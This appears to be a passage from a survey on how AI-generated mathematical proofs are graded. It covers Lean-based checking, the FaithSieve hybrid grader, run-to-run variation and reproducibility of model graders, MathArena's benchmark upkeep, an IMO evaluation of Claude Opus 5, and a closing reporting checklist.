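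AlphaProof Nexus applies the same approach to open problems. A language model writes part of a Lean proof, Lean reports what is wrong or missing, and the model tries again. The full version also ranks partial proofs and can hand smaller goals to AlphaProof, a specialised prover. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9 of 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

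That price leaves out the failed searches. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement solved. A basic version of the system, which only alternated between writing and checking, later also solved all nine. But the team ran it only on those nine, so nobody knows how it would have done on the full set.

The count of nine also overstates how many problems the system solved. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements come from seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously resolved. Two of the others remain open because the system proved only some parts or a variant. In two cases, the word "density" in the original problem was ambiguous. The system found proofs under one reading, and after people corrected the statements to specify another, it proved those too.

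The failed attempts show why formal proofs are easier to grade. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma, or cited "established results" that did not exist. In Lean, each gap remained as a `sorry`, so a program could reject the attempt immediately. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made the second mistake in prose in June's First Proof round, and a referee had to know or look up the source to find it.

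Costs depend heavily on how hard the problems are. *Eureka* (2026) reports average model charges of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts, on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems in Lean. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open Erdős conjectures and allowed $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none.

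Research papers also use Lean to check only part of a proof. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (November 2026) gives a new argument for Erdős Problem 395, which had already been solved. The problem concerns $n$ unit vectors in the plane, each multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$. Lean checked selected steps, including the last one, which deals with the signs of two remaining vectors. This rules out a mistake in those steps as stated. A reader still has to check the other steps and whether the formal lemmas fit the rest of the argument.

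### Hybrid graders

A hybrid grader uses a language model to read the proof and formal tools to check selected steps. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) splits each step into smaller inferences and has a model rate how suspicious each looks. About a third go on to closer checks. SymPy checks claims that involve only numbers. For other claims, a model writes a Lean statement, and another check scores how faithfully it represents the step. If the score is high enough, the system tries to prove the claim or, if it looks wrong, to refute it. A search that times out counts as inconclusive.

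The team tested this on proofs by GPT-4o, an older model, that mathematics PhD students had marked. Both graders in the table used GPT-5.4.

| Proofs | Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 8 of 197 | 33 of 153 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 8 of 197 | 14 of 153 |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 4 of 70 | 22 of 130 |
| University | FaithSieve | 6 of 70 | 9 of 130 |

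FaithSieve more than halved false rejections but did not reduce false acceptances. False rejections probably fell because the grader can drop an objection when Lean proves the step it suspected. GPT-5.4 alone caught about 95% of the flawed proofs, so these sets left little room to reduce false acceptances. Subtler proofs by stronger solvers would be a better test.

With its faithfulness check, FaithSieve correctly passed or failed 93.7% of the olympiad proofs. When Wang and colleagues loosened the check, letting in formal evidence about the wrong statement, the figure fell to 86.3%, slightly below the 88.3% for GPT-5.4 alone with no formal evidence.

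Even so, the check passed many unfaithful statements. Two experts reviewed 135 statements and judged 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the check had passed. Some added assumptions that weren't in the proof, some were trivially true, and others claimed less than the original step. Splitting the proof into smaller inferences also caused errors. In an audit of 50 proofs, the split version preserved the original first error in only 43.

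### Do formal checks remove shared blind spots?

Symbolic tools and proof assistants remove some of the errors that graders share. Several models might accept the false rule about Euler characteristics in Aletheia's proof, but if a model translates the rule faithfully into Lean, Lean will not accept a proof of it.

Translation into Lean can reintroduce the same blind spot. Suppose a solver applies a theorem without checking one of its conditions. A translating model that associates the theorem with that condition may add the condition to the Lean statement as an assumption. Lean then verifies the proof of that statement, which hides the flaw. Naik and colleagues saw the same silent repair in graders that read prose, but here the result also has a formal certificate.

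A faithful translation doesn't always help either. In the circular proof about $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt5)$, the solver assumed a claim that is true and easy to prove. A Lean prover could supply the missing steps itself, and a hybrid grader might then accept the solver's assumption as justified.

Adding a second model to judge translations gives limited protection. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. High agreement was to be expected, since most of these translations were probably faithful. But an expert read 70 that both models had accepted and found that three were wrong.

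The risk of an unfaithful translation grows with the number of statements translated. In the experts' sample, 11% of the statements that passed FaithSieve's faithfulness check were unfaithful. If a grader relied on five such statements for one proof, and the errors were independent, at least one would be unfaithful about 44% of the time. Formalising the whole theorem leaves only its statement and definitions for a person to check, which takes much less time than reading the proof.

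## Can another team reproduce an automated grade?

Another team can usually recompute a published score if the original team released its grader's verdicts. Getting the same verdicts by running the grader again is harder and sometimes impossible, because many graders are hosted models that their owners can change or withdraw.

People use "reproduce" for three different checks:

- *Repeating* a grade means running the same grader on the same proofs with the same setup.
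- *Recomputing* a score means checking that the released verdicts and expert marks really give the published figure.
- *Regrading* means having a different grader mark the same proofs, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. In Grayzel's test of cheap graders, GPT-OSS-120B first beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 1.5 points. Anyone can recompute that lead, because the supplementary material contains every proof's score and the code behind the paper's numbers. But the lead disappeared when Grayzel ran the graders again. The paper's main conclusion still held because GPT-OSS's average was only about half a point below Claude Opus 4.7's single score.

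### What fixes a grade

To repeat a grade exactly, another team needs the same problem set, solver outputs, marking scheme, prompt, model version, reasoning effort, tools, sampling settings and rule for combining verdicts. It also needs the same *parser*, the program that reads the mark from the grader's reply.

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, looks like a minor detail but can have a large effect. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS matched the experts' verdicts 72% of the time at its lowest effort and 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% on both settings that Grayzel tried, but ten of its 200 verdicts changed, so five must have become right and five wrong. Two runs with the same score can therefore give different verdicts on the same proof.

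A parser can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example from a benchmark of research reports, where the software graded only the text between two tags. At high reasoning effort, models sometimes left out the tags, so the software scored complete reports as empty.

Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into a reply. Gonzalez and colleagues ran the QEDBench graders at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word every time, and they expected this to make the grades reproducible. It often doesn't on a hosted model, because the server's rounding can depend on what other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the analysis may then change too. Ospanov and colleagues also fixed a random seed for Trojan-Bench,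 but a seed helps only if the host uses it and keeps the same software.

The rule a paper describes for combining marks can also differ from the rule the code applied. Because of the bug in MathArena's USAMO 2026 jury, a team that implemented the rule in the main text would sometimes get a different mark.

### Four runs of the same graders

Grayzel's replicate runs are some of the most direct evidence on how much proof graders vary. The table shows the percentage agreement with experts on the same 200 proofs. The last column is the standard deviation in percentage points.

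| Grader or rule | Four runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0, 86.1, 89.8, 90.5 | 88.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5, 86.3, 82.9, 83.5 | 85.1 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5, 82.0, 81.0, 81.4 | 81.0 | 1.1 |
| Majority of the three | 85.5, 87.5, 89.0, 87.5 | 87.4 | 1.4 |
| Unanimity of the three | 89.5, 89.5, 90.3, 91.5 | 90.2 | 0.9 |

If DeepSeek and GPT-OSS vary independently by these amounts, the gap between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. GPT-OSS's original lead of 1.5 points is less than half of that, so run-to-run variation alone could easily produce it.

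Unanimity varied least, perhaps because a stray acceptance by one grader has no effect when another rejects the proof. But with only four runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the measured one, so the difference between 0.9 for unanimity and 2.4 for DeepSeek may be due to chance.

Part of the variation may come from where the models ran, because hosting companies can run the same model with different software, numerical precision and time limits. Grayzel used OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of several companies hosting the model. A single company handled about 93% of Gemma's calls, and Gemma varied least of the three graders. DeepSeek varied most, and its calls went to ten companies, none of which handled more than a quarter.

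A simple calculation gives a little more support to this explanation. Suppose a grader's verdicts on $n$ proofs vary independently from run to run, and its average agreement with the experts is $p$. The standard deviation between runs can then be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For DeepSeek, with $p=0.881$ and $n=200$, the limit is 2.3 points. A grader would reach it only if every proof were equally uncertain, but real graders give the same verdict on most proofs every time. DeepSeek's 2.4 is therefore higher than ordinary randomness would usually produce. With only four runs, this could still be chance, and Grayzel did not test the models with the host held fixed. Grayzel advises users to choose one host and record which host answers each call.

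Grayzel ran the expensive graders, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only once on each setting. Their scores may vary just as much.

### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Once a company withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can use it to grade proofs again. According to Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available by July 2026. It was one of the seven graders in QEDBench, published in February 2026, and one of the four models on which Ospanov and colleagues tested MABGrader. Other teams can still recompute those results from saved verdicts or regrade the proofs with another model, but they can't check how much Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts would vary if it graded the same proofs again.

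Anthropic ran into this problem with DRACO, the benchmark of research reports. The DRACO paper used Gemini 3 Pro as its main grader, so Anthropic substituted Claude Opus 4.6 and kept the original grading prompt. The paper had found that changing the grader could move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' order, so Anthropic warns readers not to compare its scores directly with the paper's. With a shift that large, a new system could appear to improve on an old one just because a different model graded it.

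A model that stays available under the same name can still behave differently. Dekoninck and colleagues describe several such failures at MathArena. They affected solvers, but graders use the same programming interfaces:

- Early hosts of GPT-OSS ignored the reasoning setting and always used medium effort. The team noticed because it could not match OpenAI's published results, and ran the model itself instead.
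- The servers for the GLM models cut off requests that had been idle for several minutes, so the model returned nothing on harder problems. If a panel's software counts a missing verdict as a rejection, a time limit like this can fail sound proofs.
- Claude Opus 4.6 matched its published score on one competition but kept running out of room on harder problems. The fix was a setting that the software marked as out of date and warned against using.

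Using the same prompt for different models can also make a comparison unfair. The words "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and removing them improved its scores. A team that replaces a grader may have to change the prompt too, and then can't tell which change affected the scores.

One safeguard is to keep a fixed set of old responses with trusted labels and grade it again after every change. MathArena did this for final answers when it replaced its symbolic parser with a language model. Another is to use a model with public weights and keep a copy. The copy stays available, but its results can still depend on the software that runs it.

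### MathArena: a benchmark that keeps changing

The MathArena team continually maintains its platform. It runs new models, investigates where its results differ from the developers' own, and publishes the questions, responses and settings. It makes new research questions every month, or every three months for Lean proofs, because models may train on old ones. Each monthly edition counts towards the main ranking for three months and then remains online as an archive. A score from October therefore covers different questions from a score from June.

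Maintenance also costs money. Creating one edition of ArXivMath, the final-answer benchmark, takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review, and running the models on it costs extra. The team skipped the July 2026 edition for lack of funding.

The headline ranking is partly a prediction, because running every model on every question would cost too much. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the missing scores with

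$$p_{mq}=\sigma\big(\alpha_q(\theta_m-d_q)\big),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $d_q$ is the difficulty of question $q$, and $\alpha_q$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. When the team hid scores it already had and predicted them this way, the predictions were off by 5.5 percentage points on average. To recompute one model's headline score, an outsider may therefore need the results of all the other models as well, and adding a new model can slightly change an old one's score.

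Changes to the scoring rule can have a larger effect. BrokenArXiv, the benchmark of false claims, originally gave full marks to a response that stated that the solver could not prove the claim. The newer rule gives such a response two points out of three and reserves the third for responses that identify the claim as false. The same response therefore scores 67% instead of 100%.

MathArena also changed its *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Since August 2026, each model has run in the coding harness recommended for it. The choice of harness seems to have little effect on scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 40.4% and 42.7% in three harnesses, and a DeepSeek model scored between 45.3% and 48.1% in four. The limit on tool calls had a much larger effect on Project Euler, a set of programming problems, where increasing it from 20 to 200 raised DeepSeek-V3.2's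 score from 25% to 50%.

To test whether its conclusions depended on the grader, the team also had three stronger models regrade saved BrokenArXiv responses from September that Gemini 3.8 Flash had graded. Each agreed with the original grader on at least 96.9% of responses. The scores of 10 of the 11 solvers changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. The exception was Muse Spark Open, whose score rose from 27.0% to 34.6% with GPT-6.1 Sol as the grader, moving it from tenth place to eighth. The team found that some of this solver's responses were ambiguous or incomplete.

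This is good evidence that BrokenArXiv scores hold up with a different grader, but the task is easier than grading proofs because the grader already knows the claim is false. On USAMO 2026, where the graders judged proofs, the choice of grader mattered much more.

The wording of that contest's marking schemes also mattered more than Dekoninck and colleagues had expected, so another team needs the final text of each scheme. If a model wrote a new scheme from the same prompt, the test would be different.

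MathArena has retired all four of its contests with proofs in ordinary prose, partly because solvers had become too good at them. None of its three active benchmarks involves judging whether a prose proof is correct, so MathArena no longer produces new expert marks for testing proof graders. The old marks are still useful, but outsiders can't repeat the grading process behind some of them. Official juries marked the solutions for the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer competitions, and only the Putnam jury knew that AI had written them.

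### What five benchmarks release

For each benchmark below, other teams can reuse the proofs and their marks, but at least some of the published grading relies on a closed model.

| Benchmark | Released material | Where closed models remain |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena | Problems, solver responses, prompts, settings and code | The USAMO 2026 jury and the BrokenArXiv grader |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 solutions with expert marks, marking schemes and a grading prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro runs its automatic grader, and internal DeepMind models wrote the solutions |
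| ProofBench | 435 solutions with expert marks and marking schemes | ProofGrader runs on o3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the schemes |
| QEDBench | Proofs, expert scores and comments, both sets of marking schemes, and grading logs | Five of the seven graders, and the two models that drafted and checked the schemes |
| Trojan-Bench | 48 proofs with errors planted by people and 200 with errors planted by a model, all with marks | Many of the graders, and Claude Opus 4.6, which planted the errors in the 200 |

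MathArena publishes its competitions and the raw model answers on Hugging Face. Its code and results are under the permissive MIT licence, as are ProofBench and Trojan-Bench. Most of MathArena's problem data has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, which several competition organisers had requested. Ospanov and colleagues link to a repository for Trojan-Bench in their abstract but promise public links "at a later date" in their datasheet, which may simply be outdated.

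Other teams can regrade proofs cheaply when the expert marks have been released. Grayzel ran three open-weight models on all 435 ProofBench solutions for $2.74 and got a usable mark from every model on every solution. Repeating ProofGrader's own results requires access to o3, and repeating those of Luong and colleagues' automatic grader requires Gemini 2.5 Pro. QEDBench's released logs should let other teams recompute Gemini 3 Pro's results even though the model is no longer available.

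Another team can reproduce more of *The Open Proof Corpus*. Dekoninck and colleagues provide MIT-licensed code for repeating their experiments and for training their small grader on the expert verdicts. The repository also contains the settings for MathArena's evaluation of the 2025 IMO.

A drawback of releasing expert marks is that later models may train on them and then look like better graders than they are. Grayzel could rule this out for GPT-OSS on IMO-GradingBench because OpenAI released the model three months before the benchmark appeared. Release dates will rule it out for fewer new models.

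### Claude Opus 5 at the 2026 IMO

Anthropic reported a perfect score of 42 for Claude Opus 5 on the July 2026 IMO, where the cutoff for a gold medal was 29. The model's training data ended in May, so it could not have included the contest's solutions. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems without tools, using its highest reasoning effort and up to 256,000 tokens per attempt. If an attempt reached the token limit, the team tried again at a lower effort, which was necessary for one solution.

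A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and the team checked the schemes against public reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then graded each solution independently. A solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts also marked one solution per problem, always the first in the packet, as the team had decided in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

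The human check supports the headline claim well. Six complete solutions, one for each problem, make up a full 42-point contest entry, and choosing them in advance kept Anthropic from picking the best ones. However, the experts were not the official IMO graders, who can be harsher. NVIDIA's system lost about two points when they marked its solutions.

The claim that all 24 solutions are correct depends mostly on the panel's grades. If one of the four solutions to each of the six problems were flawed, a check of one randomly chosen solution per problem would miss all six flawed solutions with probability $(3/4)^6\approx18\%$.

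The perfect result is also weak evidence that the panel can catch errors, because three graders that accepted everything would have produced the same 24 passes. Two of the three graders come from the same company as the solver, so they may miss some of the errors it makes. Giving the panel a few solutions with known errors to the same problems would have tested directly whether it can catch them.

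An outsider can repeat parts of the test. The problems and reference solutions are public, and anyone with access to Opus 5 can generate new solutions and have experts or another panel grade them. That would test whether the model can solve the problems, but not whether the original 24 solutions were correct. The original grading would be hard to repeat because Anthropic does not name the model that wrote the marking schemes and has not made its Mythos models generally available.

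The card's account of the test omits the 24 solutions, the marking schemes, the graders' prompts and their written verdicts. Unless Anthropic has published these elsewhere, nobody outside the company can recompute the result or regrade the solutions. MathArena released the responses from its USAMO 2026 evaluation, so a mathematician who doubts a mark there can read the proof.

### A minimum reporting list

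| What to report | A failure it would prevent or reveal |
|---|---|
| The edition of the problem set and every solution graded | Outsiders can't regrade Opus 5's 24 IMO solutions from the system card |
| The final text of each marking scheme | Small wording problems misled MathArena's graders |
| The full prompt | Three or four words made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early |
| The exact model version, the date and the host of each call | Gemini 3 Pro disappeared, and ten companies hosted DeepSeek during one study |
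| The reasoning effort and token limit, with a check that the host applied them | Early hosts ran GPT-OSS at medium effort whatever the user chose |
| The tools, harness and call limits | A limit of 20 tool calls halved one model's score |
| The sampling settings and the result of every run | GPT-OSS scored anywhere from 82.9% to 87.5% on the same proofs |
| The code for combining verdicts, including how it treats ties and missing answers | A bug changed MathArena's jury rule |
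| The parser and the raw replies | Complete reports scored as empty because their tags were missing |
| Each individual verdict beside the expert's mark | Ten of Gemini's verdicts changed while its score stayed the same |
| The panel's verdicts on proofs with known errors | The IMO panel accepted every solution, so its result does not show whether it can reject a flawed one |
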